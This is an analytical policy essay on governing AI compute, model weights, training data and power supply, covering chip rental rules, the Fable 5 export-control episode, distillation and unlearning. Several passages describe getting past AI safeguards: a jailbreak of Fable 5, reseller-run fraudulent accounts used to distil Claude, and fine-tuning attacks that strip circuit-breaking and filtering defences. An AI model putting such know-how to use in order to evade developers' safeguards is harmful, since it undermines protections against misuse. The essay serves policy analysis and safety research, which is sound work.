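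Renting gives a regulator some advantages that selling does not. The provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, whereas a smuggled chip works for years and the authorities have to find it before they can do anything. The provider also records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Researchers are still trying to build similar ways of shutting off chips and measuring their use into the hardware.

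However, cutting off a customer stops only future work. A developer keeps any weights it has already downloaded, and a check that takes six months to uncover a false name may come after the training run has finished. To stop the training, the provider has to identify the customer before the run starts or notice something wrong during it.

The weak point in controlling rented chips is identifying the customer. A Chinese developer can set up a company in Malaysia with local directors, or rent from a reseller that has bought capacity from a larger cloud. The provider then sees a paying customer with valid papers. It might be able to infer from power use and network traffic that the customer is training a large model, but not whom the model is for. To find out, a regulator needs ownership records from several countries, some of which keep them secret.

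Providers also have a financial reason not to investigate their customers closely. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer who rents 2,400 H100s for a year pays $42 million. A cloud company that borrowed heavily to buy its chips may not be able to replace that income quickly. The government is in effect asking it to investigate its best customers and turn away the suspicious ones, while a less careful competitor takes the business.

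The presumption of knowledge is a sensible answer to this problem. A data centre that keeps poor records can't plead ignorance, because its supplier would have to resolve the doubt or give up the sale. This should work well where the supplier is Nvidia or a large server maker with a reputation to protect. It will work less well for second-hand chips and small dealers, where controls on physical chips have also been evaded. The allegations about Megaspeed suggest that a supplier can miss a lot even when it knows the customer and visits the site.

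The host state could help more than Washington can, because it licenses the data centres and its police can enter them. But Malaysia's trade ministry did not have details of data centres' Chinese customers in November 2026, and a country that has courted these investments has little to gain by driving tenants away. The United States is trying to change that incentive by threatening import restrictions.

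A limit on renting chips should be easier to enforce than a ban on shipping them when the use is large, continuous and through a well-known provider, and harder when the customer has a convincing foreign identity. Most large training runs fall in the first group, since few providers can offer 20,000 connected chips and each of them knows when a customer is using that many.

### The case against the rule

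Many companies complain first about the cost of complying. A small cloud provider in Europe with no Chinese customers still has to prove that to its suppliers, and prove it again when it orders more chips. The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for chip designers, server makers, cloud providers and factories. The low threshold adds to that burden, though a higher one would make it easier to split a large rental into smaller, lawful ones.

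Some opponents of limits on renting argue that a Chinese company renting American chips depends on a provider that the United States can influence, and that the provider could disconnect it in a crisis. If the company moved to Huawei's chips, the United States would lose that influence and Huawei would gain the revenue. This argument matters in the long run, but Huawei can't yet replace the rented chips. Huawei's planned 2026 output of its main chip would supply less compute than even the lowest estimate of what Chinese companies rent. The influence also achieves little if Washington never uses it, and by the time a crisis came, the customers would have trained and downloaded their models.

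Partner countries also have a grievance. The Diffusion Rule that some governments protested against is gone, but five countries now face a new licence requirement that exempts American companies. A Singaporean cloud provider has to wait for a licence to import chips that an American competitor nearby can install once its supplier files some paperwork. The United States can defend the exemption on grounds of trust, since it has more control over its own companies, but the exemption also favours them.

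China's own policy makes the US rule on renting chips more restrictive. It required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland, where US rules left them few places to put the chips. Their obvious remaining choice was to rent chips abroad, but they now need a US licence to rent more than 758 H100s.

The Chinese government responded to earlier controls by restricting metal exports and discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, which pushed buyers towards domestic ones, and it can do both again. The suspended ban on metal exports to the United States could return after 27 January 2027, three weeks before the deadline for data centres that already serve large Chinese customers.

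## Can trained model weights be controlled once they are files?

A developer that rents chips to train a model needs them only until training ends. It then has a file of weights, and the chips' owner can't stop it from running the model elsewhere. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a 100-day training run on 29,000 H100s would cost about $140 million, while copying the resulting weights costs almost nothing.

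Take a model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The file is 1.05 terabytes, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would send it in about 14 minutes:

- 1.05 trillion bytes × 8 = 8.4 trillion bits
- 8.4 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 840 seconds

### What a copier still lacks

Anyone who copies the file still needs chips to run it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 14 chips. Two eight-chip servers would be enough and would draw about 20 kilowatts, which a small company could manage.

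Running the model for many people is much harder. If each pair of servers could handle 100 users at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 160,000 H100s. That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Anyone who copies the weights also needs engineers who can split the model across many chips and keep it running, perhaps without the developer's software. The developer keeps correcting faults and training successors, but to get similar improvements, the copier must either do that work alone, without the developer's data and methods, or obtain another file.

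Copying one model therefore doesn't make anyone a leading developer. But one working copy may be enough for a harmful purpose that doesn't require many users, such as finding weaknesses in other people's software.

### Three ways to hold a model

A developer's control over its model depends greatly on how it provides the model to users. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model as a service. Others deliver the weights to customers who want to run the model on their own machines, often to keep sensitive data in-house. A third group publishes the weights for anyone to download.

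| | Paid service | Customer's own machines | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the file? | The developer and usually its cloud provider | The customer as well | Anyone who wants it |
| Can the developer measure use? | Yes, request by request | Only if the customer reports it | No |
| Can it withdraw the model? | Yes, within hours | If the customer honours the contract | No |
| Can it correct a fault? | Yes, for all users at once | When the customer installs the new version | Only by publishing a new version, while old copies remain |

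A developer that offers its model as a service can also put safeguards around it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells one of them in two forms. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, for a more limited group. A thief who took the weights could run the model without any safeguard that runs as separate software.

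The safety of weights on a customer's machines depends on the customer's security. The developer can forbid copying in the contract and sue if the customer breaks it, but a lawsuit can't undo the spread of copies. Encryption helps if the key works only inside approved chips, though this protection depends on the chips' security features.

Even a developer that offers its model as a paid service relies on another company's security if it rents that company's chips. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by limiting who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At 10 megabits a second, the 1.05-terabyte file would take nearly ten days to leave instead of 14 minutes. Text answers are so much smaller that customers would hardly notice the limit, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

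### The export control on closed weights

In January 2025 the United States added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its list of controlled exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry for them under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091.

The entry covered weights from training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending them to any country required a licence, which the bureau would refuse by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies headquartered in a group of allied and partner countries could receive weights under an exception, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

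Two further provisions dealt with weights created by or for the parties the rule was meant to keep them from. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that the bureau wrote a new foreign direct product rule for weights, so that US law could apply to some models trained abroad. The bureau also told American cloud providers to be wary when a foreign company's US subsidiary asked them to train an advanced model and hand over the weights.

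*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the control excluded open weights because nobody can contain them after publication. The control therefore applied only to files that their developers already had strong commercial reasons to keep secret. Thieves would have ignored the licence requirement, which would have mattered most to an American developer that wanted to place its weights in a foreign data centre to serve customers there.

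Like other limits based on training compute, the threshold had the weakness that better training methods let equally capable models fall below it. If those methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take roughly an eighth of that by November 2026, far below the limit.

Most public criticism concerned the wider rule's limits on chip exports, and the Trump administration said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration shelved the rule in May 2025, but the entry for weights stayed on the list until November 2026, when the rule on rented compute removed it along with the foreign direct product rule for weights. Holland & Knight describe replacements for the old controls on chips, but none for the control on weights.

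The Vanguard USA quotes the government's statement that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rule's control on model weights therefore provides no evidence of how well such controls work.

### How fast a developer can withdraw a model

In June 2026, while that entry was still on the list, the Commerce Department applied a different part of export law to two specific models. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific leading AI model.

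Anthropic began releasing Fable 5 on 9 June. An Amazon researcher then found what the government considered a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that block questions about hacking. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

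The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer worldwide by midnight. Open sessions with Fable 5 ended in an error, requests from other companies' software failed, and new sessions started on another Claude model, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* from am.ee.

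Withdrawing the models from everyone took less than seven hours, and nobody had to find the users. The same order would have had very little effect on open weights, because everyone who already had the file could have kept using it.

The cut-off was fast but imprecise. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. That would have been difficult because many requests reach a model through another company's software, and the model's developer may not know who typed them.

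It is harder to judge whether the government had good grounds. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and been unwilling to address the concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses without specifying which of these uses the models made possible.

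Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

The government could also act quickly because it consulted little. Kessler, the export control official, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

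A provider can offer a service to some customers and not others, so a government can also slow a release without stopping it. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Is access to a model an export?

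The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical choke points. The June order is a partial counterexample, since a model that runs on its developer's servers does have such a choke point. But it worked because Anthropic complied, and the order's legal basis was doubtful.

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Giving a foreign national a model's weights would probably count. It is much less clear that letting them query the model would, because they never see its weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it. The bureau's old advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion.

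The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can reproduce part of the model. The article draws a close parallel with ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the object code that machines run, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model's abilities should make every conversation with it one.

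Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, would treat individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. Its advantage is that the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce had restricted whole models, not particular answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

Export law therefore gives a government firmer grounds for controlling a file of weights than for controlling a service, but controls on a service are easier to enforce. A government can switch off a service within hours, though it may lack the legal power to do so. Once the file is public, ordering anyone to withhold it would make little difference.

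### Distillation

A competitor can learn from a closed model without getting its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Most leading developers don't allow competitors to do it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It says that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges:

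- MiniMax, more than 13 million
- Moonshot AI, more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, more than 150,000

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the developers bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a single customer. The pattern is visible only across accounts, when hundreds of them send near-identical questions on the same narrow subject.

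According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected answers from Claude, asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and had it grade other responses, which produces scores that can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It based its accusations on network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which it says matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It also mentions support from unnamed industry partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the claims without confirming them. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these companies and supports export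 controls against China.

Anthropic's count of the exchanges is more credible than its conclusion that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The company can count requests on its own service, but it can't observe how much the answers improved somebody else's model.

No one could build a leading model from the answers in these 16 million exchanges alone. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be roughly 32 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's share would be about 300 million. Developers train leading models on trillions. Even a small collection may still be valuable, because well-chosen examples can teach a nearly finished model a great deal about a narrow skill such as coding.

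Distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that this strengthens the case for chip controls. But distillation also weakens those controls, because it reduces the compute that a follower needs to catch up.

Anthropic has responded by building software to look for suspicious patterns, checking some kinds of customer more strictly, and sharing information with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. Those two aims conflict, because a clear explanation that helps a student also helps train a competing model. Banning an account stops further collection, but someone else still has a file of the answers already collected.

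The November 2026 rule does little to prevent distillation, because leading American models typically run on servers inside the United States, where the rule's limit on rented compute doesn't apply. Developers still rely mostly on their own terms of service to prevent it.

### Open weights

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, restricting access to a closed model keeps others from getting its general level of ability for only a few months. The gap is an average over many tests, so a particular dangerous ability could take more or less time to appear in an open model.

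Supporters of open weights emphasise independent research. A safety researcher with the file can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A paid service usually allows much less of this, and the developer can retire the model or close the researcher's account.

Open weights also protect users against being cut off. After the June order, a British minister said the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty. A hospital or government that runs an open model on its own chips doesn't need continued permission from a company in California or officials in Washington.

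The same independence protects people who want to do harm. They can retrain a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and no provider keeps a record of what they ask it. Anthropic required that data from customers' use of Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could find and stop jailbreaks. A publisher of open weights has no such data and cannot withdraw the model if it discovers a serious danger after release.

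How much this matters depends on what an open model adds to what people can already get. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it defended Fable 5 by saying that other public models could find the same flaws. The comparison supports publishing a model that is no more capable than those already available, but it is a much weaker argument for publishing one that would be the most capable anyone could download. It can also mislead over a series of releases, because each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, while together they make available an ability that no one would have published in one step.

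Because publishing weights cannot be undone, developers have a reason to delay it, though not necessarily to rule it out. A developer that first offers a model as a service can watch how people misuse it, correct faults, and still publish the weights a few months later. But outside researchers would then have to study the newest models on the developer's terms when the models' dangers are least understood.

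## Who can restrict, share or withdraw data?

Training data are as easy to copy as model weights, but control over them is spread more widely. Only a few developers can make a leading model, whereas writers, hospitals, carmakers and website users all produce data. A firm can share its data without losing any, so the law on who owns data affects how widely people use them.

### Ownership and sharing

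In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) study this effect with a mathematical model of an economy. In the model, every sale generates data, just as every mile driven in a Tesla gives the company data that helps it improve its self-driving software. Firms become more productive as they get more data, whether from their own customers or from other firms. But when a firm shares its data, its customers lose some privacy and the firm is more likely to lose its market to a competitor.

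Suppose a firm's own data and other firms' data have equal weight. In the simplest version of the model, the data available to each firm are then proportional to:

½ × share of its own data that it uses + ½ × share of others' data that it can use × number of firms

If 100 firms use all their own data and share none, the result is 0.5. If each also lets the others use half of its data, the result is 25.5, or 51 times as much. Data contribute only modestly to production in Jones and Tonetti's main example, where output per person is proportional to this result raised to the power of about 0.064. Sharing would still raise output per person by about 29% with 100 firms and about 49% with 1,000. Sharing a fixed stock of chips could not produce this gain, because chips are rival.

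A firm that owns its data sells little of it, for fear of helping a competitor replace the firm. Society would lose much less than the firm would, because the competitor can make the same product. Customers who own their data don't have this fear, so they sell it to many firms and withhold some mainly to protect their privacy. The table gives the main example from Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper, where welfare combines what people consume with the value they place on privacy.

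| Who controls the data | Share that other firms can use | Welfare, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who weighs every cost and benefit | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, when the law forbids them to sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

The ranking is more credible than the sizes because Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that each firm's data are equally useful to every other firm. In practice, one hospital's scans help another hospital but not a carmaker. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* points out that the conclusions depend on how the economists define data and rivalry.

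Extra data may not be worth much to a developer that already has plenty. In the image-recognition experiments that Jones and Tonetti use, doubling the number of images cut the error rate by roughly 6%. A developer shut out of half of a very large collection might therefore do only slightly worse than one with access to all of it.

Their warning about bans on data sharing still seems right to me, even if the 60% loss in the table is too large. Tonetti told the American Economic Association that such laws protect privacy "in a really costly way".

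### How holders keep data to themselves

Data are sometimes easier to keep exclusive than ideas. Engineers who change jobs take their ideas with them, but an employer can encrypt a huge collection of data and monitor who copies it. Carmakers all know about machine learning, for example, but each keeps its own driving records secret.

A holder can also share data under a contract that forbids the licensee from passing them on. The contract binds only those who signed it. If the file leaks, the holder can sue the licensee but usually has no contract with a stranger who finds a copy.

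Data stays exclusive longest when its holder has a continuous supply of new data. People who use a chatbot generate new questions and corrections every day, so a thief who copies one year's data doesn't get the next year's. Reddit, a discussion site, sells AI developers continuing access to its users' posts. Others may already have the old posts as files, but developers get new posts through a service that Reddit can cut off.

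### What each legal tool acts on

A government or court can try to control where data are held, whether they are copied, or what happens to a particular holder's file. The table compares the effects of each approach once copies and trained models exist.

| Tool | Acts on | Copies already elsewhere | Models already trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation and transfer rules | Where the data are and who receives them | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
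| Copyright | Copying | The copier may have to pay, if a court can reach it | Unsettled; so far, mostly money |
| Deletion order | The holder's file | No effect, unless the order covers other recipients | The holder destroys them, if the order requires it |

### Rules on where data may go

Data localisation laws require certain data to be kept inside a country, while transfer rules limit who abroad may receive the data. Because files can be copied, a duty to store a copy at home doesn't by itself keep foreigners from having another. It does put a copy within reach of local courts and police, unless the state has promised not to interfere with the server, as with a data embassy.

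China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" inside the country. Under provisions issued in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before sending any important data abroad. It also needs one before sending abroad personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Many smaller transfers need only a standard contract or a certificate. The rules would cover hard drives that engineers carried to Malaysia to use with rented chips if the drives held such data, but a customs officer can't tell what data a drive holds by looking at it.

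The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. For other countries, a sender typically uses standard contract terms and must check that the recipient can honour them under local law. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mainly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. TikTok had also told the regulator that it stored none of this data in China, but later discovered that it had stored some. EU law treats remote viewing of data as a transfer, whereas US export law long did not treat remote use of a chip as an export.

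The United States also restricts data sharing, under the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule bans some data deals with six "countries of concern" and restricts others. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at the CU Anschutz medical campus, lists the six as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. Full enforcement began on 9 July, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”*. eCFR's *Title 28* shows that the rule was still in the federal code a year later.

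The rule applies above certain amounts, such as genetic data on more than 100 Americans, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or health data on more than 10,000 people. It applies even if names are removed or the data is encrypted. One of the Department of Justice's reasons, SecurityWeek reports, is that these countries could use the data to build AI systems that pick out people for blackmail or espionage. The rule also covers recipients elsewhere that are at least half owned by companies or people from these countries, much as the chip rules depend on a buyer's ultimate parent company.

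Such rules have little effect on the public text that developers use to train language models. They also leave a gap for trained models, because a company can train a model where the protected data are stored and send only the weights abroad. European regulators narrowed this gap somewhat in December 2024, when they said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

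Copyright applies to publicly available text, and Bartz v. Anthropic is the largest test so far of what an owner can get from it. Authors sued Anthropic over millions of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup held in 2025 that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but did not extend that protection to downloading pirated copies.

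A court approved Anthropic's copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a fund of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books before fees and costs. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025).

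Anthropic did not have to destroy any models. One objector asked for their deletion, but the court said this went beyond the settlement. The court quoted Anthropic's statement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially, but made no finding on whether this was true. The case therefore leaves open what a court would do about a commercial model trained on pirated books.

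Despite the settlement's size, authors can still sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. The settlement sets no precedent for other developers, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several parties have appealed.

Still, the payment gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on. At an assumed $30 each, new copies of all 482,460 books would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of the settlement. But if other courts follow Judge Alsup, an author whose book is on sale can't use copyright to keep it out of training, because a developer only has to buy a copy.

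### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than the court did in Bartz. Several of its settlements require a company to destroy what it built from improperly obtained data as well as the data:

- In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage app, agreed to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.
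- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data it had collected from children without their parents' permission, destroy any algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its facial recognition system and any models it had built from them, and to stop using such surveillance for five years.

Without these orders, a company could delete data it wasn't allowed to collect and still keep the benefit of it. The orders are hard to check, though, because an inspector can't search every drive for a copy of a file. The FTC therefore depends largely on sworn reports and the threat of penalties for lying.

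The companies in these cases lost specialised systems that they could replace or do without. Destroying a leading language model would waste a training run worth $100 million or more and cut off all its users, perhaps because of a tiny part of its training data. A regulator would find that harder to justify, and the developer would have more reason to fight it in court. If the developer had already published the weights, an order to destroy the model would leave everyone else's copies intact.

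### Why a trained model can't simply forget

An administrator can delete one record from a database because each record is stored in its own place. But training a model spreads a document's influence across billions of weights, and each weight reflects many documents. The only sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the document, which takes the compute of a full training run.

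Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to make a model lose particular knowledge, which they call unlearning. Circuit breaking, one of the best-known methods in 2025, trains the model further so that dangerous text no longer produces the usual pattern of activity inside the model, while ordinary text still does.

Such methods often seem to hide knowledge without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. In the paper's own experiments, models protected by circuit breaking quickly lost that protection when trained on Wikipedia text chosen without regard to biology. A customer who adapted such a model for an innocent purpose could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

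Unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining when a court orders a developer to remove data, because the model might pass every test in an inspection and then regain the knowledge after a routine update.

### Keeping dangerous text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried removing the text before training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens, and compared those given all the data with those given a filtered version.

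The two-stage filter first searches each document for listed terms related to biological threats. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small AI classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the first stage flags, 8–9% of the total.

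The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, which cover knowledge related to biological weapons but are considered safe to publish. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

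The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is around $100, so the price of compute would not stop most attackers. Good text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think the supply of such data could become the main obstacle for an attacker. They also say nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting dangerous data relates to the damage it can do.

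Filtering has a serious gap, because a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

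The models were also far smaller than leading ones and weak even for their size. The study is good evidence that filtering out this kind of knowledge works better than correcting the model afterwards, but it doesn't show how a much more capable model would behave if it could work out the missing facts.

A developer that keeps its weights private may even benefit from the gap. It could train a model without the dangerous material, then let approved scientists use the model with a separate database containing that material. The developer could later withdraw access to the database, which it couldn't do for knowledge in a published model.

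### Restricting data on pathogens

If attackers are held back by a lack of good data, limiting the supply could make filtering last longer. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) take up this idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Their framework has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* explains that the level for a type of data depends on how much it would add to the dangerous abilities of an AI model trained on it, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily, and that each level has its own technical restrictions.

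Sorting data by the abilities they could give a model is harder than listing dangerous pathogens, a challenge Lawfare discussed with two of the framework's proponents. Experiments on a fairly harmless virus might teach a model something that also applies to a deadly one. A list of pathogens would miss those data, while a loose definition of a dangerous ability could cover a lot of ordinary biology.

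The case for restricting data is stronger in biology than in most fields. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological models to keep learning from large datasets, because scientists do not know the rules of biology well enough to program them into the models. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), summarizing the National Academies' work, adds that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

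Much of the data that might be restricted is already public, and new restrictions can't recall it. For example, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the genomes they trained the model on. But they published the weights, and viral genomes are available in public databases, so anyone can download both and train the model further.

The framework's proponents answer this by focusing on newly created data. Such restrictions would come too late if future models need only published genomes. They could still help if models need careful measurements of how thousands of mutations change a virus, because much of that data doesn't exist yet and producing it takes laboratories and money. I find the proposal persuasive for such measurements but weak for genomes alone.

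Even narrow restrictions could do harm during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data on a dangerous pathogen and have the least time to apply for permission. Secure systems that let approved researchers analyse data without downloading them would reduce this harm. The rules would also need an exception for outbreaks that takes effect within days.

### Where data controls can be enforced

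Data controls work best before release, when few people hold the file and somebody has power over them. A research funder can require secure storage as a condition of a grant, and a laboratory can keep its measurements off the internet. Neither has to find copies on other people's computers. After release, the law can still punish particular users, but only if they have something a court or regulator can reach.

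Copyright holders can collect more easily from an identifiable company with assets than from anonymous operators. In 2024 a federal court in New York ordered the operators of Library Genesis, one of the pirate libraries in the Bartz case, to pay textbook publishers $30 million. Nobody had identified the operators, so the publishers had no one to collect from. Anthropic, which downloaded books from the same library, has an office in San Francisco, American customers and a great deal of money, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case.

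A foreign AI developer falls between these two. If it has no American assets, authors may win a judgment and collect nothing. If it sells to American customers, a court can order it to stop or can seize what those customers owe it. The US bulk data rule avoids part of this problem by punishing the American seller, who is under US jurisdiction, but it does not affect data that the foreign buyer already has.

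## Who decides where electricity for AI goes?

Power stations have to produce electricity at almost the moment somebody uses it, because batteries can hold only a little of what a large city or data centre needs. Nearly all electricity reaches its users by wire. A utility owns the local lines and substations, and a grid operator balances supply and demand across a region. If demand exceeds supply for long, the whole grid can fail, so the operator has to be able to turn away new users and cut off existing ones.

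State and local officials in the United States can often stop a company from getting electricity for its chips, though they have almost no say over which chips it buys or what data it downloads.

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At full load all year, it would use:

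- 946 megawatts × 8,760 hours = about 8.3 TWh
- 8.3 ÷ 485 = 1.7% of the world total

The regional share matters more to a grid operator because power from elsewhere can't always reach the site. A data centre of that size in Texas would add about 1% to the record demand on the state's main grid.

### From a site to a working connection

Suppose a company wants 200 megawatts for a new data centre. The utility and the grid operator use a computer model of the grid to test whether it could supply the site even if a line or power station failed. If it couldn't, they work out what new equipment it needs. The company then signs a connection agreement, pays for at least some of that equipment, and finds someone to sell it electricity. The order varies, but a typical American project has to get past all these bodies:

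| Step | Who can refuse or delay | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowner, city or county | Land use, noise, water |
| Grid study | Utility, grid operator | Too little capacity, poor technical data |
| Grid connection | Utility, state regulator, equipment makers | Unpaid costs, late transformers |
| Supply contract | Power producer or retailer | No spare output, weak credit |
| Environmental permits | State or local agency | Air pollution, run-off from building work |
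| Approval to switch on | Grid operator | Unfinished tests, unmet conditions |

No single decision-maker can supply the power alone, but almost any of them can delay it, and delay is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the model, opening a year late in the United States would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data centre's value over its lifetime, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $441 million.

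In one model, a major project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The model relies mainly on public data and contestable assumptions, so its dollar figures are rough, but the 18-month gap between Germany and the United States is large enough to matter even if the model is somewhat inaccurate. A body that can delay a grid connection by a year probably has more influence over where companies build than one that sets the price of power.

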